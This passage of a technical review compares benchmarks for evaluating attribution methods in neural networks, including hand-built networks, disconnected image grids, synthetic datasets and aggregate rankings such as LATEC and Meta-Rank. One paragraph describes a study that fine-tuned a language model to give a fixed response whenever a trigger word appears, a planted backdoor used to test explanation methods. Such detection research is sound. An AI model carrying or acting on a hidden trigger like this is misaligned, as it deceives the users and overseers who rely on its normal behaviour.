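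SmoothGrad² also loses its large lead. Applied to integrated gradients, it scores 0.075, slightly above plain SmoothGrad but well below integrated gradients alone. IDSDS deletes the same squares for every method, so a map can't score higher by marking a compact region for removal. Squaring also removes the sign of the scores.

The ranking of methods hardly depends on the type of fill or the training run. It had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the rankings for random and blurred fill, and at least 0.996 between training runs. With 64 patches instead of 16, the ranking was still similar, but most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the maps had almost no relation to the measured effects at this finer scale.

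### What IDSDS found about model design

IDSDS uses only the order of the drops in output, so rescaling a model's outputs doesn't change the score. This let Hesse and colleagues compare different networks. Most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. On the transformer, a version of LRP designed for that architecture tied for first with integrated gradients using the noise reference. Scores fell as networks became deeper or wider, and rose when Hesse and colleagues removed the batch normalization layers. Removing the bias terms as well raised scores further for most methods. Maps of the logit scored higher than maps of the softmax probability.

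BagNet-33, a network that classifies small pieces of the image separately and averages the results, scored by far the highest, at 0.797. Another network designed to be explainable, a B-cos version of ResNet-50, scored 0.314. BagNet-33's accuracy after fine-tuning was 68.37%, more than 8 points below ResNet-50's. Hesse and colleagues see a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well attribution methods can explain it.

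A low IDSDS may reflect interactions between patches in the model as well as errors in the attribution method. Deleting one patch from BagNet's input removes little more than that patch's own contribution, so the falls in the logit nearly add up, as they must for a map of separate scores to describe them fully. In a deeper network, the effect of deleting a patch depends more on the other patches, so no list of 16 numbers can describe it fully.

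### The same idea for text

Language models have the same problem with missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on texts with masked tokens, so that these tokens become a normal part of its input. Performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer unusual for the model. Like IDSDS, this approach changes the model once and then uses it for every attribution method.

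*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a score for images, text and time series that is meant to resist the change in the data. To test the score, the paper adds increasing amounts of random error to the maps from one attribution method, so the correct ranking is known. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than existing tests. This check is useful and could also be applied to ROAR and ROAD, but random error also makes a map rougher. On images, a test that gave smoother maps higher scores might recover the same ranking, so a second check should compare maps that are equally smooth.

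## Testing against answers known in advance

Adding random error to a map can show whether a test detects a worse map, but not whether any map is right. To find that out, an experimenter has to know in advance which features the model uses. An experimenter who sets a network's weights by hand knows exactly what it computes. Cutting connections in a trained network guarantees that some pixels can't affect the output, but doesn't show how credit should be divided among the others. The least strict method is to change only the data, so that certain features decide the correct answer, and then assume that the trained network relies on them.

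### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each isolate one behaviour, like a unit test in software. One adds up weighted inputs, another lets some inputs cancel others, and another computes a logical AND. The researchers derived the correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0, and measured each method's mean squared error against these scores on 1,000 inputs. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers on the same data.

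The table gives the error on the hand-built network, then on the trained one. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding the features in random orders.

| Method | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Meaningful zero | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
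| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.045 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.072 |

On the hand-built networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are exact in three of the four columns. Gradient times input fails when a value of zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0, because multiplying by zero always gives a score of 0. Integrated gradients avoids this only if its reference is not zero.

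All three gradient-based methods fail when features cancel. In the earlier model ReLU(2a - b), the expression inside the ReLU is -1 at a = 1 and b = 3, so the output and the gradient are both 0, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline returns (0, 0). The Shapley values are (1, -1), because adding a first raises the output to 2 and adding b then returns it to 0.

The errors in the column for interacting features depend on how credit is divided between the features. Suppose a switch sets the weight of a number x to 1 when off and 3 when on. With x = 1 and the switch on, the output is 3. The Shapley value, with zeros as the reference, assigns 2 to x and 1 to the switch. Gradient times input assigns all 3 to x, and the scores of integrated gradients add up to 3, so the zero errors of these two methods imply that the benchmark's answer also assigns all 3 to x. Both divisions are defensible,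 and the error of Shapley value sampling in this column partly reflects the benchmark's choice between them.

Kernel SHAP has the largest error in three columns. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, which fits nonlinear functions badly. That can't be the whole reason, because the same fit gives exact Shapley values for any function when all the subsets are included. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values and has an error of only 0.010 on the AND network. Kernel SHAP's error more likely comes from sampling too few subsets, which is avoidable because ten features have only 1,024 subsets.

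The tests also exposed a bug in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should ignore these features, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalization step that Captum applied to the softmax outputs instead of the logits. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the bug.

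Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, a paper from the ICPR conference of August 2026, extend the idea to images. They built convolutional and transformer classifiers for which they know each pixel's contribution. Among the widely used methods they tested, they found four problems:

- The maps represent positive and negative contributions with unequal accuracy.
- They highlight every instance of a concept, even if only some instances affect the output.
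- They explain nonlinear relationships incorrectly.
- They don't show when the absence of a feature puts an image in a class.

### Image regions that cannot reach the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used networks trained on ImageNet and controlled which pixels could reach the output. They had introduced the approach in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They join four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid and compute a map for the class in one cell. With A⁺(p) for the positive part of the score at pixel p, the localization score of cell i is

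$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{cell }i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)} .$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25. In an ordinary grid, a dog in one corner can raise the network's score for another breed in the opposite corner, so a map that marks both dogs may be right. In the disconnected grid, the network processes each photograph separately and each cell has its own output layer, so any credit outside the target cell is an error. To make the test harder, Rao and colleagues put pictures of the same class in two opposite corners.

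| Method | Disconnected grid | Ordinary grid, map at the input | Ordinary grid, map at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Near-perfect | Poor | Very good |
| LRP, positive contributions only in most layers | Near-perfect | Strong | Strong |
| Vanilla gradient; guided backpropagation | Near-perfect | Poor | Noisy |
| Grad-CAM | Credits the disconnected copy | Very poor | Very good |
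| RISE | Poor | Poor | Inconsistent |

Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradient over all positions. For example, a channel on a 2×2 grid might respond with 1 to butterflies in the top-left and bottom-right cells and with 0 elsewhere. Only the top-left butterfly can affect the output, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other three cells. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 1/4 and so gives both butterflies a score of 1/4, for a localization score of 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the butterflies scores of 1 and 0, for a localization score of 1.

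This weakness comes from the formula, so it can affect a network of any size. It is also one of the problems Brandt and colleagues report from their hand-built networks, so later work supports the 2022 finding.

The gradient-based methods pass because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Guided backpropagation passes too, although it fails randomization tests. The disconnected grid doesn't measure accuracy inside the target cell, so a map that is uniform within that cell would still get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

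LRP's near-perfect result is less secure than it looks. Rao and colleagues describe a change to the network that leaves every output the same but moves nearly all the relevance to the disconnected cells. They insert a layer in which one unit carries the sum of the disconnected activations and another carries its negative. If the connected photograph contributes 2 and the disconnected ones add up to 98, the next unit computes

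$$2+98-98=2 .$$

A rule that follows only positive contributions divides the relevance of 2 in the ratio 2 to 98, so the connected photograph gets 0.04 and pixels that can't influence the output get 1.96. The epsilon rule would assign 98 and -98 to the two extra units, and these cancel further down. Real networks are unlikely to contain such a pair of units, but the example shows that a high score for this version of LRP depends on how someone wrote the network.

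### Data designed so that certain features decide the answer

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated pictures of three to ten solid shapes, each paired with a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A correct map should mark the sphere. They trained a network to answer such questions. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they evaluated the maps for those questions, about 39,000 in total.

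Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on the target object. For an object of K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K top-scored pixels that lie on it. The table gives mass accuracy followed by rank accuracy.

| Method | All objects asked about | Only those above 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.65 |
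| SmoothGrad | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.82 / 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.77 / 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.55 |

These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the same questions. With a black reference image, integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures. Its 0.71 comes from a reference filled with the dataset's mean colour, which is close to the grey background of the pictures, so background pixels score nearly zero whatever the network does. This helps explain why integrated gradients puts 97% of its score on objects of some kind, slightly more than LRP does, even though it puts less than LRP on the correct object.

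Grad-CAM probably ranks last for two reasons. Its maps are coarse, which matters less on large objects, where its rank accuracy matches the vanilla gradient's. The question also enters the network only after the convolutional layers, so a channel may respond to every sphere in the picture. The information about which sphere matters is then in how the gradient varies across positions, and Grad-CAM loses it by averaging the gradient over those positions.

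Arras and colleagues think their results conflict with the randomization tests, which Grad-CAM passes and guided backpropagation fails, and suggest that randomization is too far removed from the actual prediction. Their group includes Samek, who co-wrote the original LRP paper, so it has a stake in the ranking. Their LRP result looks hard to reconcile with the proof by Sixt and colleagues, because the best-scoring version uses the α = 1, β = 0 rule in every hidden layer. A map spread evenly over three or more objects would put at most a third of its score on the target, whereas LRP put 85% there.

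The two results are compatible, however. Sixt and colleagues changed the class that the map explains, which alters only the relevance at the output. Changing the question alters the activations inside the network, which LRP uses to divide the relevance. An LRP map could therefore mark the right sphere and still look the same whether it explains the answer "metal" or "rubber".

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tested more than the location of attributions. They generated 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can redraw any picture without a given part, which leaves no hole in the image, and they trained the networks on birds with missing parts so that such pictures would not be unfamiliar input. The correct importance of a part is the fall in the trained network's logit when that part is removed.

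The first number in the table is the overall score, which averages three measures: whether the map finds the relevant parts, whether it ranks them correctly, and whether it changes with the class. The second number is the ranking measure alone, (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average Spearman correlation, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
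| Integrated gradients | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
| LRP version for transformers | n/a | n/a | 0.86 / 0.74 |

Repeating the training changed the overall score by up to 0.039, so the first two methods are effectively tied on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, even integrated gradients reaches a correlation of only 0.18 with the measured importance of the parts. LIME's overall scores of about 0.3 are misleading because its yes-or-no maps have no values for two of the three measures, which Hesse and colleagues entered as zeros. On the third measure, LIME scores between 0.86 and 0.91.

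The most recent benchmark of this kind uses tables of numbers. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated three tasks with 20 features each, only five or six of which determine the class. He trained a network on each task and measured the Spearman correlation between the attribution scores and the contributions implied by the formula that generated the data.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
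|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies the gradient by a matrix computed from all the training gradients, which suppresses directions in which those gradients are usually small. Its lead is clearest in the share of the score that goes to the irrelevant features, which is 0.244 on the sparse task, compared with 0.409 for DeepLIFT SHAP.

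That lead may not indicate faithfulness. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network fitted all the training labels, including those that random noise had made wrong, but reached only about 85% accuracy on new data. A network that memorizes noisy labels could use the irrelevant features to do so, and a correct map of that network would then show them. The formula also may not match what the network computes. The label depends only on which of three class scores is largest, so adding the same function to all three would change the "correct" attribution without changing any label.

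In an older benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) prepared pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which they knew only that a feature matters more in one than in the other. This knowledge is weaker but safer, and it implies that attribution maps should give the feature a higher score where it matters more. They found that some methods are more likely than others to give high scores to features that don't matter. The disconnected grid later demonstrated this problem for Grad-CAM without relying on training.

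### Why verdicts on LRP and integrated gradients differ

Integrated gradients is exact on several hand-built networks and does well on the cartoon birds in FunnyBirds, but it does poorly on ordinary grids of photographs. Much of this difference comes from how each test adds up the scores. Suppose half the pixels in a photograph outside the target cell score 1 and the other half score -1. The grid test adds only the positive scores, so the photograph counts as important. FunnyBirds sums all the scores within each part of the bird, so positive and negative scores like these would cancel.

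Results from blurring, which lets neighbouring scores cancel, support this explanation. Rao and colleagues found that blurred integrated gradients at the input localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer on VGG-19. A moderately wide blur also raised the correlation between the two methods' localization scores from 0.30 to 0.78.

Much of the usual gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients disappears if both explain the same layer. Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer, where the network has already located the object, while integrated gradients normally traces the output back to the pixels. Deletion tests may also favour integrated gradients because deleting the pixels highlighted by a scattered map damages more of the picture. FunnyBirds removes whole parts, so scattered maps don't have this advantage.

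LRP's results depend most on the propagation rule. Arras and colleagues found that LRP performed very poorly on CLEVR-XAI when every layer used the epsilon rule. On grids, Rao and colleagues used the gamma rule in most of the convolutional layers and found that localization at the input was poor with γ up to 0.01 but good with larger values. They suggest that following positive contributions preserves the signs from the last layer, where localization is already good.

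A localization test doesn't penalize a rule for leaving out negative evidence. In the earlier example ReLU(2a - b), the α = 1, β = 0 rule correctly credits a but gives b zero, which a test of exact values or signed effects would count as an error. We therefore can't predict from a high localization score how this rule would do on the cancelling features in XAI-Units, whose evaluation didn't include LRP or Grad-CAM.

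How scores are pooled over colour channels can also change the result. For mass accuracy, Arras and colleagues found that squaring the channel scores before adding them worked best. If 10 target pixels score 3 each and 90 other pixels score 1 each, the target has 25% of the total. Squaring raises its share to 50% without changing the ranking of the pixels. Squaring also removes the signs, so CLEVR-XAI can't show whether a method distinguishes evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

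### Do the results carry over to large trained models?

The main objection to these tests is that success on a small or artificial model may not carry over to a large trained one. Lee and colleagues concede this, and their own results partly support it. Shapley value sampling clearly beats integrated gradients on the hand-built network with cancelling features, but integrated gradients does slightly better on the trained network. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient rarely vanishes completely.

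The methods differed more on a larger model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to produce a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In the version that responds most reliably, removing one token at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger. Shapley value sampling assigned it 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. Integrated gradients had been exact on several small networks. One possible reason for its low score here is that it follows a straight line between token representations, through points that correspond to no word.

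Katakam's rankings didn't carry over either. When he ran ROAR on two real datasets, about incomes and credit card defaults, all five methods scored within 0.01 of one another. AGOP-IxG, first on the artificial data, ranked last on one and third on the other. ROAR averages the maps into a single ranking of features for the whole dataset, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it doesn't support it.

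Lee and colleagues reply that only an artificial model guarantees that the expected answer is the right one. Hesse and colleagues add that controlled tests remain useful as long as methods still perform poorly on them, and recommend using natural images as well. Their later IDSDS study on ImageNet provides a partial check, and three of the findings from the cartoon birds held up there: VGG-16 was easier to explain than ResNet-50, taking absolute values hurt integrated gradients, and BagNet had the highest score. An independent replication with a different measure would be more convincing, because the same group ran both studies and both measure the effect of deleting one region at a time.

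The objection applies much less to failures than to successes. If a method gives the wrong answer on a network with ten inputs, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on one with millions, unless someone can explain why the cause of the error would disappear, as Lee and colleagues try to do for cancelling features. No such explanation is available for Grad-CAM's error of crediting a disconnected butterfly, because Rao and colleagues found the error in full-sized ImageNet networks and the averaging that causes it is part of the method.

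## Combining many tests into one ranking

Of the 11 methods tested on ResNet-50 in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Benchmarks combine such mixed results into one ranking, and the rule they use can determine which method comes first.

Suppose method A beats method B by 0.40 on one test and loses by 0.01 on two others. Averaging the scores puts A first, but averaging the ranks puts B first, because a rank ignores the size of a lead. Ranks can combine tests with different units, but they also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose two tests give the order A, B, C, D and a third gives B, C, D, A. The mean rank is 2.0 for A and 1.67 for B, so B wins. If the benchmark leaves out C and D, the mean rank is 1.33 for A and 1.67 for B, so A wins.

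### How LATEC gets from scores to ranks

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents LATEC, a large benchmark that applies 20 metrics to 17 methods. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, including deletion, insertion, pixel flipping, region perturbation, ROAD and infidelity. Six measure robustness, which is how little a map changes when the image changes slightly, and three measure complexity, which is low if a map concentrates on a few pixels. None of the 20 is a randomization test, so guided backpropagation's failures on those tests do not lower its rank in LATEC.

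For images, Klein and colleagues used ImageNet, a set of aerial scenes and a set of retina scans, each with a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer. The ranking works as follows:

1. Score 50 images for every combination of dataset, network, method and metric.
2. Rescale the scores.
3. Take the median of the 50 scores.
4. Average the medians over the nine combinations of dataset and network.
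5. For each metric, rank the 17 methods from best to worst.
6. Average each method's ranks over the 11 faithfulness metrics, and do the same for the other two criteria.

Klein and colleagues also report the standard deviation of each method's ranks, which shows how much its rank varies from metric to metric. The table gives the results for nine of the methods on images.

| Method | Mean faithfulness rank | Standard deviation | Pixel flipping | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD |
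|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 3.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 3.9 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 3.8 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.6 | 5.3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3.3 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Vanilla gradient | 10.7 | 3.0 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 4.0 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
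| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 2.7 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM have similar means, 7.5 and 8.0, but their ranks on individual metrics differ widely. Integrated gradients ranks 1st on deletion and 12th on ROAD, while Grad-CAM ranks 12th on deletion and 4th on ROAD. Someone who trusts one of these tests more than the other has a clear reason to choose between the methods, but the means don't show it.

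Mean ranks near the middle are also hard to distinguish from chance. If 11 unrelated metrics ranked a method at random among 17, its mean rank would be 9 with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Every method from gradient times input to the vanilla gradient has a mean rank within 2 of 9. DeepLIFT SHAP, Expected Gradients, LRP and Kernel SHAP are further from 9, so chance is a less likely explanation for their positions.

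Klein and colleagues similarly tested whether each method's ranks from the faithfulness metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. The variation was significantly lower for Expected Gradients in all nine combinations of dataset and network, for Kernel SHAP in seven, for Grad-CAM in five, for integrated gradients in three and for occlusion in none.

### What the ranks leave out

The rescaling in step 2 can reverse the order of two methods. In the paper's flow chart, the 50 scores of each combination are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a combination includes the method, so each method is rescaled separately. Suppose a method has deletion areas of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three images. They become 0, 0.5 and 1, with a median of 0.5. A second method with areas of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0, 0.33 and 1, with a median of 0.33. A low area is good, so the second method now ranks higher,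 although it did worse on every image. Elsewhere, the appendix describes rescaling by metric and dataset, which conflicts with the flow chart. Only this second version would justify the ranking, because it would preserve the comparison between methods if they all share one scale.

LATEC also sets all negative scores to zero, because Grad-CAM and the attention-based methods have none. For ReLU(2a - b), this changes the integrated gradients scores from (4, -1) to (4, 0). It affects every metric that compares the scores with increases and decreases in the output. Hesse and colleagues found in IDSDS that keeping the sign improved integrated gradients considerably, so LATEC may underrate that method.

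Kernel SHAP's low rank is weak evidence about the method in general, because Klein and colleagues estimated its scores from only 10 runs of the model. They divided the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224 by 224 image, so the fit had to find 196 numbers from 10 outputs. LIME used the same settings and came last, with a rank of 14.7. These ranks are a fair warning about using either method with so few runs, but they are not evidence about Shapley values.

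"LRP" again covers several rules. On the convolutional networks, LATEC used the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 for most layers and the epsilon rule for the linear ones, but it used another rule on the transformer. LRP ranks 1st on the sufficiency metric, which checks whether images with similar maps also get the same prediction, and between 11th and 16th on the other metrics. Sufficiency counts for one eleventh of the mean, although Klein and colleagues point out that it hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 or 100 images from 1,000 classes rarely contains several with the same label.

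Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it also does well on robustness, with a mean rank of 4.2 compared with 7.7 for DeepLIFT SHAP. Robustness has its own literature, including a 2026 test suite called FASS. But high robustness doesn't show that a method is faithful, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

Expected Gradients comes last on all three complexity metrics. Weighting the three criteria equally would therefore drop it to a mean of 9.0 and put DeepLIFT and integrated gradients first, both at 6.3. Klein and colleagues avoid this by keeping the criteria separate. They also distrust the complexity metrics, which treat every pixel individually and so count a compact region as complex.

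The recommendation is less secure outside images. On 3D point clouds, where LATEC compares 14 methods, Expected Gradients has a mean faithfulness rank of 8.0, slightly worse than the average of 7.5. LIME comes first, at 5.2. On 3D medical scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics produce the same ranking of the 17 methods, which mostly follows the order in which the paper lists them. The scores were probably tied or undefined, in which case the software would have ranked the methods by their position in a list. The mean ranks for the scans include these three metrics.

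### Why the metrics disagree

An appendix to the LATEC paper attributes the disagreement partly to resemblance between a metric and a method. For example, occlusion covers squares of 50 by 50 pixels, and region perturbation also replaces squares. Occlusion ranks 3rd on region perturbation but 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which remove much smaller groups of pixels. Integrated gradients gains a similar advantage when its reference input matches the test's fill value.

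Klein and colleagues found that pixel flipping, insertion and deletion gave similar rankings, as did faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, which both correlate attribution scores with changes in the output. ROAD and monotonicity correlation, which compares scores with the uncertainty of the output, were negatively correlated with these metrics. Both were designed to correct weaknesses in the others. Across all 17 methods in LATEC, the deletion and ROAD ranks have a Spearman correlation of -0.18, so a method's rank on one is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

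A study with only two metrics can therefore get almost any winner, depending on which two it uses. In LATEC, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients tie for first place on insertion and deletion with a mean rank of 2.5, followed by integrated gradients at 3. On ROAD and IROF, which removes whole superpixels, the winner is Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the channels without using gradients. Score-CAM has a mean rank of 2, compared with 3.5 for Grad-CAM and 9 for integrated gradients.

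Klein and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should include a diverse set of metrics. This is sensible, but a plain average gives the most weight to whatever kind of metric researchers have published most often. The five similar metrics hold five of the 11 votes. Counting them as one vote and keeping the other six as they are gives the following means:

| Method | Each metric counts once | Five similar metrics count as one |
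|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 6.9 |

DeepLIFT SHAP stays first, Expected Gradients falls from 2nd to 5th, and Grad-CAM rises from 9th to 3rd. Neither way of counting is obviously correct, since nobody knows how many independent properties the 11 metrics measure.

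Similar tests can rank the same method very differently. Pixel flipping and deletion both remove the highest-scored pixels first, and their rankings of the 17 methods have a correlation of 0.75, but integrated gradients ranks 10th on one and 1st on the other. LATEC changes 224 values at a time in pixel flipping and 50 in deletion. The appendix describes deletion once as an area under a curve and once as a correlation between scores and outputs, so the two tests may differ in more than step size.

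### SmoothGrad makes little difference in LATEC

LATEC's main ranking leaves out SmoothGrad because of an ablation, a side experiment that changes one component at a time. In it, Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad and VarGrad to five methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP. They didn't add either to the vanilla gradient, although most papers use "SmoothGrad" to mean a smoothed vanilla gradient.

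Klein and colleagues found that SmoothGrad did not clearly improve faithfulness or robustness. With SmoothGrad, the mean faithfulness score went from 0.390 to 0.394 for integrated gradients and from 0.392 to 0.383 for Expected Gradients. The largest change was for DeepLIFT, from 0.422 to 0.345. These means are hard to interpret because they appear to add up raw scores with different meanings, such as infidelity, where lower is better, and faithfulness correlation, where higher is better. Klein and colleagues do report that SmoothGrad substantially improved complexity scores for three of the five methods.

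LATEC presents the result as contradicting Hooker and colleagues, who got very large gains in ROAR. Those gains came from SmoothGrad² and VarGrad, so the result for plain SmoothGrad doesn't contradict them. LATEC didn't test SmoothGrad², and the two papers' VarGrad results come from different tests because LATEC has no retraining metric.

### Meta-Rank counts wins

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (ECCV 2024) presents Meta-Rank, a benchmark that uses only one kind of test but repeats it in 26 cases. Each case removes pixels from the images of one dataset and records how one network's accuracy falls. The benchmark covers 13 combinations of dataset and network and tests each twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and once removing the least relevant first (LeRF).

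To combine the cases, Meta-Rank counts how often each method beats each other method. If method p beats method q in a share P of the cases, the difference between their scores κ should equal the log-odds:

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A method that wins 20 of 26 cases has odds of 20 to 6, so its log-odds are ln(20/6), or 1.20. If two methods win 13 cases each, the log-odds are 0. An extra win changes the log-odds more near the extremes, so going from 24 wins to 25 adds 0.73, while going from 13 to 14 adds only 0.15.

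Eight methods form 28 pairs, which gives 28 equations for eight scores, and in general no set of scores satisfies them all. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 20 of 26 cases. The first two results put A ahead of C by 2.40, but the third puts A ahead by only 1.20. The usual compromise is a least-squares fit, which makes the squared errors as small as possible. If the scores also add up to zero, as they do in Meta-Rank's table, each score is the sum of a method's log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of methods m:

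$$\kappa_p=\frac1m\sum_{q\neq p}\ln\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}.$$

In the example, A gets 2.40/3 = 0.80, B gets 0 and C gets -0.80.

| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Vanilla gradient | -0.05 |
| LRP | -0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | -0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | -0.97 |
| Deconvolution | -3.97 |

Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation. It drops negative signals in the backward pass but ignores whether a unit was active in the forward pass. Its score of -3.97 shows a weakness of log-odds, which are minus infinity when a method loses all 26 cases to a rival. If a method wins at least one case against every rival, its least-squares score can't fall below 7·ln(1/25)/8, or -2.82. Deconvolution therefore probably lost every case to at least one rival, and the software must have replaced infinity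 with some finite number. The size of deconvolution's deficit depends on that number, and so does part of the lead of any method that beat it in all 26 cases.

Small differences in the middle of the table mean little. Reversing the result of one case between two evenly matched methods changes the gap between them by about 0.04, which is also the gap between LRP and guided backpropagation. The 26 cases also aren't independent. Ten come from one dataset of aerial scenes, so that dataset has more influence than ImageNet, which supplies six.

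The paper explains the success of gradient times input by the stability of its maps, but the fill value could also explain it. On linear models, zero fill favours gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero reference, the two methods that lead the table. Even a benchmark with hundreds of cases would have this bias if they all used the same fill.

### How far the rankings in Meta-Rank vary

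Before combining the cases, the paper measured how well their rankings agree, using the Spearman correlation for three networks on three datasets. It called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

- Between two networks on the same dataset, 2 of 18 correlations were strong. Both were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on pictures of food.
- Between two datasets with the same kind of network, 5 of 18 were strong.
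- Between the two removal orders, with everything else the same, none of nine was strong.

A limit of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method moves four places and the four it passes each move by one, the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 1 - 6·20/504 = 0.76, which is already below the limit. Many of the remaining pairs may therefore have similar rankings except for one or two methods. The counts show that the exact order rarely carries over, but not that the rankings are unrelated.

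The paper also compared the same network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The rankings hardly changed, especially from epoch 100 on. This suggests that the differences between networks aren't just measurement noise, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the weights of a nearly finished network change little from one stage to the next. In IDSDS, Hesse and colleagues compared separate training runs, which is a harder test, and the ranking was stable there too.

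The paper then reports results for four of the cases using ROAD, which makes the removed pixels less conspicuous and was designed to make the two removal orders agree. None of the correlations between these cases was strong. Four of the six pairs differ in both the network and the dataset, which makes agreement harder to achieve, but the correlations weren't strong for the two pairs that differ only in removal order either. On pictures of food with Inception-v4, for example, LRP came first in the MoRF order and last in the LeRF order.

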